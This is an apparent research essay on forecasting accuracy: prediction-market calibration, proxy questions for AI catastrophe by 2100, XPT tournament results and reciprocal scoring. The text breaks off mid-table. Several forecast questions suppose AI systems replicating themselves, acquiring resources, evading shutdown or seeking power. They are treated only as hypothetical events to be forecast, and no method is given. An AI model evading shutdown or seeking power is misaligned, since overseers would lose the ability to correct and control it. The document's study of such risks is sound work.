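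Gilead's team found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when much of the relevant information was still unavailable. They became more accurate later mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

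The original preprint concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The version published in PNAS is more cautious. Its abstract, quoted in full in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), mentions systematic errors in some highly consequential areas and says that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events. As NEWSru.co.il reports, the platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

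Because good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative, Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, judges prediction markets by the Brier score instead. If researchers group N forecasts by their stated probability, the average score splits into three parts:

```
Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)
```

Group k contains n_k forecasts of p_k, and a share o_k of its events happened. The share across all groups is o. The first term is the calibration error. The second improves a forecaster's score when the groups differ in how often their events happen, and it is zero for someone who gives every event the same probability. The third depends only on the events. Decker found that markets consistently beat outside forecasts on most subjects, with sports bookmakers the main exception. The good calibration in these archives therefore isn't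 the result of forecasters simply repeating base rates.

The number of forecasts in an archive can overstate how much evidence it provides about unlikely events. Hypermind, a play-money prediction market, compared its record with those of two larger rivals. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average calibration error of 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Kalshi's figure covers 347,373 markets, but 88% of them had prices between 45 and 50 cents, mostly because Kalshi lists many short-lived contracts that are close to coin flips. These markets provide no evidence about whether a 2% forecast is calibrated, and excluding them lowers Kalshi's error to 0.7 points.

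Average errors in percentage points are also a poor guide to the accuracy of small probabilities. An error of 1.6 points hardly matters for a forecast of 50%, but for a forecast of 2%, it could mean that the events happened 0.4% of the time, or 3.6%. Researchers would need about 3,000 independent forecasts to measure the true frequency of events forecast at 2% to within half a percentage point. They would need about 61,000 to achieve the same relative precision for events forecast at 0.1%.

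### Low prices and distant dates

Trading records from Kalshi and Polymarket show how much calibration varies by subject and horizon. They cover 353 million trades on 429,000 yes-or-no contracts. Researchers can summarise the errors with a slope θ, which converts a price p into a corrected probability:

```
p* = p^θ / (p^θ + (1 − p)^θ)
```

A slope of 1 means prices need no correction. When the slope is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events are even less likely than their prices indicate. The table uses slopes from Kalshi to convert a price of 10 cents into a probability in different cases.

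| Contracts | Slope | Corrected probability at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, last hour | 0.99 | 10% |
| All subjects, more than a month ahead | 1.32 | 5% |
| Sports, more than a month ahead | 1.74 | 2% |
| Politics, a week ahead | 1.83 | 2% |
| Weather, at its lowest slope within two days | 0.69 | 18% |

The same price can therefore correspond to a probability of 2% or 18%. For distant events, long shots are usually overpriced. With the average slope for contracts more than a month from resolution, a price of 5 cents corresponds to a probability of 2%, and a price of 2 cents to 0.6%. But the second figure is an extrapolation, because the main estimates use only prices between 5 and 95 cents, which excludes the prices that matter most for rare catastrophes.

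One likely reason long shots are overpriced is that betting against them ties up money. Suppose an event a year away is impossible but its contract costs 2 cents. A trader who knows this can make about 2% by paying 98 cents for a contract that returns $1 if the event doesn't happen. If the trader could earn 4% in a savings account and the exchange pays no interest, correcting the price isn't worth it. A 2-cent price for an event many years away may therefore not match anyone's best estimate of its probability.

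These records also show how much dependence can matter. On Kalshi, prices in large political trades were further from the truth than prices in single-contract trades. The gap in slopes was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.75 if every trade counts as separate evidence. But trades in the same market share an outcome, and resampling whole markets gives an interval of 0.13 to 1.29. This is about 2.5 times as wide, the same widening that would result from losing about five-sixths of the data. On Polymarket, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. When the analysis also allows for several markets depending on the same event, about half of the variation in slopes between subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise.

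### An early pool of AI forecasts

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. The resulting AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023) analysed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

The tournament's questions asked for quantities, such as a test score or a number of papers, so the crowd assigned probabilities across a range of possible values. Prieto checked where the true value fell in each range. If the forecasts were calibrated, 10% of the true values should fall below the crowd's 10th percentile, 50% below its median, and so on. A question about a quantity therefore also tests small probabilities, because the crowd gives a 10% chance that the true value will fall below its 10th percentile.

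Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions together, because errors on different subjects largely cancelled out. When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the crowd had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, by an amount that could be due to chance.

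The pooled test was also weak. Even with 69 independent questions, the standard test he used detects only deviations of at least about 16 percentage points. If only the lower tail had been wrong, a quarter of the true values could have fallen below the crowd's 10th percentile without the test detecting it. That tail did show signs of miscalibration. When the crowd was too optimistic about progress, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

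Prieto also found that about 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range, but their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on Metaculus. Forecasts with longer horizons were no worse than the rest. This is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the questions with the latest deadlines hadn't resolved yet.

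It is hard to draw a conclusion about AI progress from these results. Prieto points out that one set of questions concerned supercomputers used mostly for numerical simulations, and that the number of new papers may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The analysis did show that forecasts can appear unbiased overall despite large errors in both directions.

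A small pool of forecasts can tell us little about calibration. Top forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of Metaculus questions, and 23 of the yes-or-no questions had resolved when Prieto analyzed them. He estimated a measure of overconfidence for which 1 means well calibrated and lower values mean underconfident. The 95% interval ran from 0.145 to 1.001, so the forecasters could have been anywhere from severely underconfident to well calibrated.

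### From a calibrated platform to one forecast

Suppose a platform has published 10,000 forecasts of 2%, and 200 of the events happened. If it also publishes a 2% forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100, its record on the other events doesn't by itself show that this forecast is reliable.

If a platform assigns a 2% probability to each of 10,000 independent events and every forecast is right, about 200 events should occur, with a standard deviation of 14. If the forecast is wrong for one AI event, whose true probability is 90%, the expected total rises only to 200.9, a change too small to notice. The platform's record therefore supports its AI forecast only if the errors in that forecast are likely to resemble the errors in the others.

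One reason to doubt this is that platforms favour questions that interest traders and resolve soon. Science, technology and health together made up only 4% of Hypermind's 1,141 markets. Many of Hypermind's questions were also contested, and 38% of those with yes-or-no answers resolved as "yes". People who forecast such questions well have shown they can follow the news and weigh evidence about familiar kinds of events. For a question about AI catastrophe, there is much less news to follow and there are no earlier cases.

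The questions in a pool can also be too easy. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues that a fair test of long-range forecasting needs questions in a "Goldilocks zone of difficulty". Nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years in advance, but it was easy to see that Pakistan was a greater nuclear proliferation risk than Ireland. If organisers fill a pool with questions like the one about Ireland, a forecaster can look well calibrated at low probabilities without knowing much.

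A group of forecasts can look perfectly calibrated even when every forecast in it is wrong, because the events differ in probability. Suppose that of 1,000 events given 2%, 900 had a true probability of 1% and 100 had a true probability of 11%. About 20 should happen, just as the forecasts implied. An AI catastrophe could belong with the 1% events or the 11% events, and more data of the same kind would not show which. Comparison with a rival forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would expose the problem much faster. The rival's log score would be better by about 0.013 nats a question on average, enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the rival's favor after roughly 230 independent questions.

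Errors that differ by subject can also cancel out in an average. If 100 technology events forecast at 2% really had a 0.5% chance, and 100 election events forecast at 2% had a 3.5% chance, the expected total would still be four events. Gilead's archive has a similar pattern, with probabilities too high for technology and too low for elections. Someone who wants to correct a forecast of AI catastrophe must decide which errors apply. The archive's technology forecasts are a reason to lower it. The tournament's benchmark forecasts might be a reason to raise it, because AI systems improved faster than the crowd expected. But faster progress could also bring better safeguards, so neither correction is clearly right.

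The incentives also differ, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that humans will go extinct. A prediction market with an excellent record on elections could still misprice extinction for reasons that never affected its other contracts.

### The case for pooling

Pooling can still expose badly overconfident forecasters when outcomes are related. If the 3% forecasts were right and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, the chance of 30 or more of the 200 events happening would be only about 2%. Such a record would be a good reason not to take the forecaster's next 3% literally, whatever its subject.

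Pooling also helps show whether people choose their small probabilities carefully. One person who says 2% may have thought about the difference between 2% and 10%, while another may just mean "unlikely". Their forecasts on hundreds of resolved questions can reveal the difference. If both later say 2% about an AI catastrophe, it is reasonable to give more weight to the one whose earlier small probabilities matched how often the events happened, even though that person could still be wrong about AI.

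The most careful version of the argument treats each domain as one observation. For example, events given a 2% chance might have happened between 1% and 4% of the time in each of twelve domains. If a thirteenth domain is like a random draw from the same source, the chance that its frequency falls outside the range of the other twelve is 2/13, or about 15%. This is a sound reason to expect small probabilities in a new domain to be roughly right. But the argument has only twelve observations, however many contracts each domain contains, and it assumes that AI is a typical domain. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because forecasters with good records elsewhere have kept making errors in the same direction.

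Organisers could make pools more like forecasts of AI catastrophe by choosing questions that combine low probabilities with long horizons. *Long range subjective probability* recommends questions about the cumulative risk of slow changes, such as shifts in national borders or the spread of nuclear weapons. Forecasters could estimate the probability of such a change in each country within 25 years, which would give organisers outcomes from many countries. Organisers would still have to treat neighbouring countries as related, since one war can redraw several borders, and wait 25 years for the full results.

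## Short-term questions as proxies for a long-term event

A proxy question resolves soon and provides evidence about a question that resolves late or never. For example, whether an AI system evades shutdown by 2030 could be a proxy for whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. Karger and colleagues proposed new forecasting tournaments built on such questions, because debates about distant risks tend to stall when nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims.

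People use proxies in two ways. They may treat the answer to a short-term question as evidence about the catastrophe, for example by judging a takeover more likely after an AI system evades shutdown. Or they may treat it as evidence about the forecasters, and give more weight to the long-term views of those who predicted the answer correctly. Both uses rest on assumptions that aren't tested when the short-term question is resolved.

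### Evidence about the event

Let X be the distant event and Q the proxy. The rules of probability tie a forecaster's estimates together:

```
P(X) = P(Q) × P(X|Q) + P(not Q) × P(X|not Q)
```

P(X|Q) is the probability of X if Q happens. Suppose a forecaster gives X a 10% chance and Q a 30% chance, and would raise the estimate for X to 16% if Q happened. These three numbers fix the fourth:

```
P(X|not Q) = (0.10 − 0.30 × 0.16) / 0.70 ≈ 0.074
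```

If the deadline passes without Q, the forecaster should therefore lower the estimate for X to about 7.4%. The 30% chance of a 6-point rise offsets the 70% chance of a 2.6-point fall. A consistent forecaster cannot expect a proxy to raise their estimate on average, because anyone who expected that should already have raised it.

When Q resolves, organisers can score the 30%. Its Brier score is 0.09 if Q doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. They can't score the 16% or the 7.4%, because those are forecasts of X. A second forecaster might also give X 10% and Q 30%, but lower the estimate for X to 4% if Q happened. If Q doesn't happen, this forecaster should raise the estimate to 12.6%. The two forecasters get the same score on Q and then revise their estimates for X in opposite directions, and the result doesn't show which of them is right.

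Testing the link between a short-term question and a long-term event requires outcomes for the long-term event. There are none for AI catastrophes, so forecasters have to base the link on theory or judgement.

### A search for questions that would change minds

The project with 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI risk was largely a search for good proxies. They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics read background material, argued on a forum, and held a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

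The discussion changed the forecasts little, with the worried group's median falling from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

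Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants gave the probability of Q and the probability of catastrophe if Q happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe without Q from the identity above. For most of these questions "no" was the more likely answer, and in that case a participant's updated probability of catastrophe would be the calculated one, which they had not been asked for directly.

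To measure how informative a question was, Rosenberg and colleagues used the divergence D, which also gives the average evidence per trial when two forecasts compete:

```
Value of information = P(Q) × D(P(X|Q)‖P(X))
                     + P(not Q) × D(P(X|not Q)‖P(X))
```

This is the average improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to Q before forecasting X. Dividing it by the value of learning whether X happens gives a percentage. The proxy in the worked example scores about 2.5%. In the project, the median worried participant's best question scored about 5%, and the median sceptic's about 10%. For a worried participant who initially gives X a 25% chance, a question that scores 5% might be about an event with a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate for X would fall to about 6% if that event happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't.

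The table gives group medians for some of the questions. Before considering any of these questions, the median worried participant put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

| Outcome by 2030 | Chance, worried | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, worried | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
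| Three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI's goals | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

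Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense if those people will have learned something important by then, but it leaves open what evidence would persuade them. The two groups' other top questions didn't overlap. The worried group's were about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Faster economic growth, often discussed as a sign of transformative AI, would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group.

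A sceptic's low starting probability limits how much any proxy can be expected to change their forecast. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% must, to be consistent, give themselves at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above. Even a sceptic who is open to persuasion may therefore find that every 2030 question has little value on average.

### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

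The question in the first row of the table was expected to bring the two sides closest together. It refers to METR, an organisation that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, or a similar project. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair of opponents for whom the question had the median value. The sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and the worried participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

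| METR's finding by 2030 | Sceptic's estimate | Worried participant's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave a 15% chance to a positive finding and the worried participant 31.5%. Using 22% as a compromise, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, to 21.48 points, because they calculate the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then apply it to the gap. By either calculation, the most promising question would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

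A positive finding would push the two participants' estimates further apart. Without one, the worried participant's estimate would fall and the sceptic's would barely change. The one-point reduction in the expected gap depends on whose probability for the finding we use. With the worried participant's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own estimate to fall. With the sceptic's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9 points.

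This follows from the identity. If two people agree on how likely Q is, and the same person will remain more worried whatever the answer to Q, then learning the answer can't narrow the gap between them on average. A proxy helps to the extent that they disagree about how likely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical ideal case. Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that it would be 90% likely if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Nearly all their disagreement is about whether the explosion will happen, so learning the answer in 2030 would settle it.

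The participants found no question like that, probably because they disagreed mostly about later events and about what the earlier ones would mean. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. With a forecast that late, a sceptic would learn little from an uneventful 2030.

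They also disagreed about which way some of the evidence pointed. Several worried participants said that a positive finding from METR would reassure them, since it would mean that evaluators could catch the problem early. Others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. These participants are a real example of the two forecasters who get the same score on Q but draw different conclusions from it.

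The estimates of the links were also unstable. Participants answered two slightly different versions of the METR question. After ten minutes' thought on the first, the median sceptic said a positive finding would raise the chance of catastrophe to 0.25%, but after about an hour's work on the second, the estimate was 1%. The worried group's probability for the finding itself fell from 40% to 25%.

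Several questions together might close more of the gap than one, but nobody can add up their separate contributions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the project, notes in its summary that participants didn't say how the questions were related. If METR finds power-seeking AI, AI is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems by itself, so discovering that too would add less than discovering it alone.

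### Asking experts for warning signs

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better proxies in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate substantially. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

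Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and gives a new probability of extinction on each branch. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for resolution. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had also taken part in the collaboration, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used their answers, along with ratings meant to stand in for those of worried experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. If someone's numbers broke the rule that P(X) must be at least P(Q) × P(X|Q), the survey prompted them to revise.

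For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows the average value of some questions from each source, as a percentage of the value of learning whether AI causes extinction.

| Question | Source | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
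| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | Platform | 0.14% |

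Among questions due in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Popular questions are a weak baseline because platforms don't choose them for what they reveal about extinction. The comparison also favours the interview questions because the same superforecasters had helped to select most of them in the first round.

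Some of the averages depend on one person. For the question about AI cutting people off from money and voting, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Based on these answers, the question has 25% of the maximum value. Without this person, the average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. But after correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two individual questions.

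Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the chance of extinction under all sixteen combinations of four top questions. Their combined estimate would rise about elevenfold if all four events happened and fall by about 70% if none did. Nobody had estimated combinations during the collaboration, so these estimates partly fill that gap. By then, two of the seven had revised their starting estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the four questions had come due. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or the exercise of working through scenarios, may have caused the revisions. These revisions were larger than the changes most of the proxies would have caused.

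Eleven worried experts rated random subsets of the questions. On average, they rated questions due in 2050–2070 at 5.9% of the maximum informativeness, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030. The question they rated most informative was whether anyone would have built a safe AI system with general human-like abilities by 2070. If they are right, a forecaster who wants better evidence about 2100 must wait for much of the century.

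Both studies measure how informative a question is by how much people expect to learn from its answer, given their own beliefs, so someone with a mistaken theory of how AI leads to disaster can rate a useless proxy as excellent. In 2030 researchers will be able to check whether participants revise their estimates as they said they would, but this won't show whether the revisions were justified.

### Evidence about the forecasters

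The second way to use proxies is to ask many short-term questions, see who forecasts them well, and then look at what those people believe about the long term. Researchers then don't have to link each question to the catastrophe. The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, planned for this kind of analysis. Its 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions with short, medium and long horizons and predicted one another's forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

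By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, covering AI, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to the outcomes that occurred.

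| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

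The four outcomes were not independent, because language models' general improvement contributed to all of them. If we treat them as a single outcome, the likelihood ratio is only about 3 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they had been independent, their likelihood ratios would have multiplied to about 65 to 1.

The Olympiad result also depended on that year's problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the exam had included a second very hard problem, the same systems would probably have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked more accurate. A yes-or-no proxy with a threshold can resolve differently because of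 details like this, even when the underlying ability is the same.

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on these two climate questions.

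Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the 3rd percentile.

But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one based on no change and the other on current trends continuing. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

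### What a correlation near zero means

FRI then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result counts against the claim that the tournament has already shown which side to trust. It is much weaker evidence that forecasting skill is unrelated to being right about existential risk. With 169 participants, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than about 0.15, so the study could have detected a strong relationship with measured accuracy. But 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. Suppose only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16, which such a study could easily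 miss.

The risk estimates may be imprecise too. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey for the project in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Any remaining effect would also pull the correlation towards zero.

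Everyone also forecast the same 38 outcomes, a problem that more participants wouldn't solve. If progress in language models had stalled after 2022, the superforecasters would have scored better on the four AI questions in the table, and accuracy might have been correlated with low estimates of AI risk. The correlation comes from one run of history, in which surprises in AI and climate technology happened to favour different groups.

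The questions may also have been poor at separating the two sides. According to the tournament's report, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people make nearly the same forecasts, no outcome can make one much more accurate than the other. The success of the simple formulas suggests a similar limitation. Extending a trend line involves no assessment of extinction risk, so if a formula that does this can match the experts on these questions, answering them well can't have required much of the judgement needed to assess an AI takeover.

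### What 2030 could add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. These questions cover US spending on computer research, employment in rich countries, global temperature, clean energy, deadly epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons. Other surveys give results sooner, including the yearly one that Epoch AI analysed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, but researchers can use the XPT to follow the same people over much longer periods.

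One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by 0.99/0.91, or 1.09 to 1. On the collaboration's METR question, the worried group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%, so a positive finding would favour the worried group by 25 to 1, and the lack of one would favour the sceptics by 1.3 to 1. If none of these events has happened by 2030, the sceptics will gain some credibility on each question, but the gains won't simply multiply because the questions overlap.

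The XPT's results for 2030 will also allow a more direct test of whether skill carries over from one horizon to another. The organisers plan to compare participants' accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If those who did well over two years also do well over eight, there would be more reason to take their longer forecasts seriously; otherwise, their short-term record would be a much weaker reason to trust their views about 2100. Even if two-year and eight-year accuracy are strongly related, applying that result to forecasts for 2100 would mean extrapolating to a horizon of 78 years and to a kind of event that none of the resolved questions included.

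FRI leaves open how much anyone should revise their view of 2100 if one side turns out to be mostly right about 2030. That depends heavily on how likely it is that skill at forecasting 2030 carries over to 2100. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to the collaboration's final medians of 20% and 0.12%, which puts the probability of catastrophe at about 10%. If the 2030 results favour the sceptics by 3 to 1 and the observer applies that ratio directly to the long-term forecasts, the estimate falls to about 5%. If the observer thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that skill carries over, it falls to about 9%.

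## Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

Proxy questions can take years to resolve. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, a method that scores forecasters within days by comparing their forecasts with one another's instead of with the outcome. They designed it for distant events and for questions about what a policy would have changed.

Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them at random into two groups that can't communicate. Everyone forecasts the same thing, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years. The organisers then pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the second group's median is 4%, a member of the first group who said 5% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who said 20% has 0.0256.

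The organisers can pay forecasters before anyone knows whether the event will happen. Forecasters therefore no longer gain by giving extinction a 0% chance, unless they expect the other group's forecast to be close to 0% too.

### Three forecasters and one prize

Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same number, and nothing otherwise.

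An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If all three say 500 million, anyone who switches loses the prize, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if all three say 100 million, or all say 0. The organiser can't reward only the careful answer, because the purpose of the contest was to find out what that answer is.

Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by adding assumptions about the contest. Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person does. The prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. Anna will then say 500 million, so no other number can win. Bob and Charlie could still both say 0, since neither could win by switching alone, but they have no good reason to, because 0 can never win and 500 million might.

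One hard worker is enough here only because all three answers must match. Karger and colleagues recommend that organisers use medians in practice, and then one hard worker is too few. If Anna belongs to a group of eleven and the other ten say 0, the group's median is 0, and the other group does best by also saying 0. At least one of the groups would need a hard-working majority to rule this out.

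For AI risk, the most doubtful assumption is that careful work leads everyone to the same number. After debating AI risk, the worried forecasters still had a median of 20% and the sceptics 0.12%. If a group of 13 people held exactly these two views and seven were sceptics, replacing one sceptic with a worried forecaster would move the median, and therefore the "right" answer, from 0.12% to 20%.

### When a forecaster knows something the others don't

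Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they alone know. Suppose everyone has read an estimate of 100 million deaths, and Anna's own research, which she trusts equally, points to 500 million. Her best estimate is 300 million, so she expects the others' research to point to about 300 million too. She expects them to average that with the published figure, which would make their median forecast about 200 million. If she cares only about the prize, she should submit 200 million. If the others reason the same way, they will lower their forecasts too, and everyone will then have a reason to go lower still, until they all repeat the published 100 million.

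*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. It cites a 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen that simple rewards for agreement can at best elicit common knowledge. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams who share information freely will usually find whatever one member has found. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if each person's chance is 1%, the chance that all of them miss it is 60%.

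Karger and colleagues also give a formal model in which honesty is the best policy. A forecaster who submits f gets a payoff of:

```
U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)
```

Here θ is the true value, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of the forecaster's effort. π is the size of the prize, and α is how much the forecaster cares about being right for its own sake. Each forecaster has a private estimate of θ, which is more precise if they work harder. These estimates are right on average and their errors are independent. Forecasters have no other information, such as a published figure they could repeat, so each does best by submitting their own estimate.

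The model shows why it helps to recruit people who care about the truth. Suppose everyone adds 50 million to their estimate. If α is zero, nobody gains by stopping, because the forecasts are still close together. If α is even slightly positive, each forecaster prefers to add a little less than the others do, so the only stable amount to add is zero.

To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having judges rate the forecasters' explanations. To prevent collusion, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams. An experiment that Lehmann describes provides some evidence that collusion is a real danger. People repeatedly played a simple game that rewarded them for matching one another's reports, and they soon settled on false reports that paid better. People paid a fixed fee were more truthful.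 But the game was easy to exploit and telling the truth took no effort, which isn't the case in forecasting.

### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with people from Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants. They kept 1,284 of the 1,479 participants, excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or repeatedly gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

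Participants in one group could win $100 prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes. Those in a second group could win them for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random. The table shows the median participant's error in each group, on a scale where the control group's average is 0, its standard deviation is 1, and lower values are better.

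| Group | People | Error, 50th percentile only | Error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
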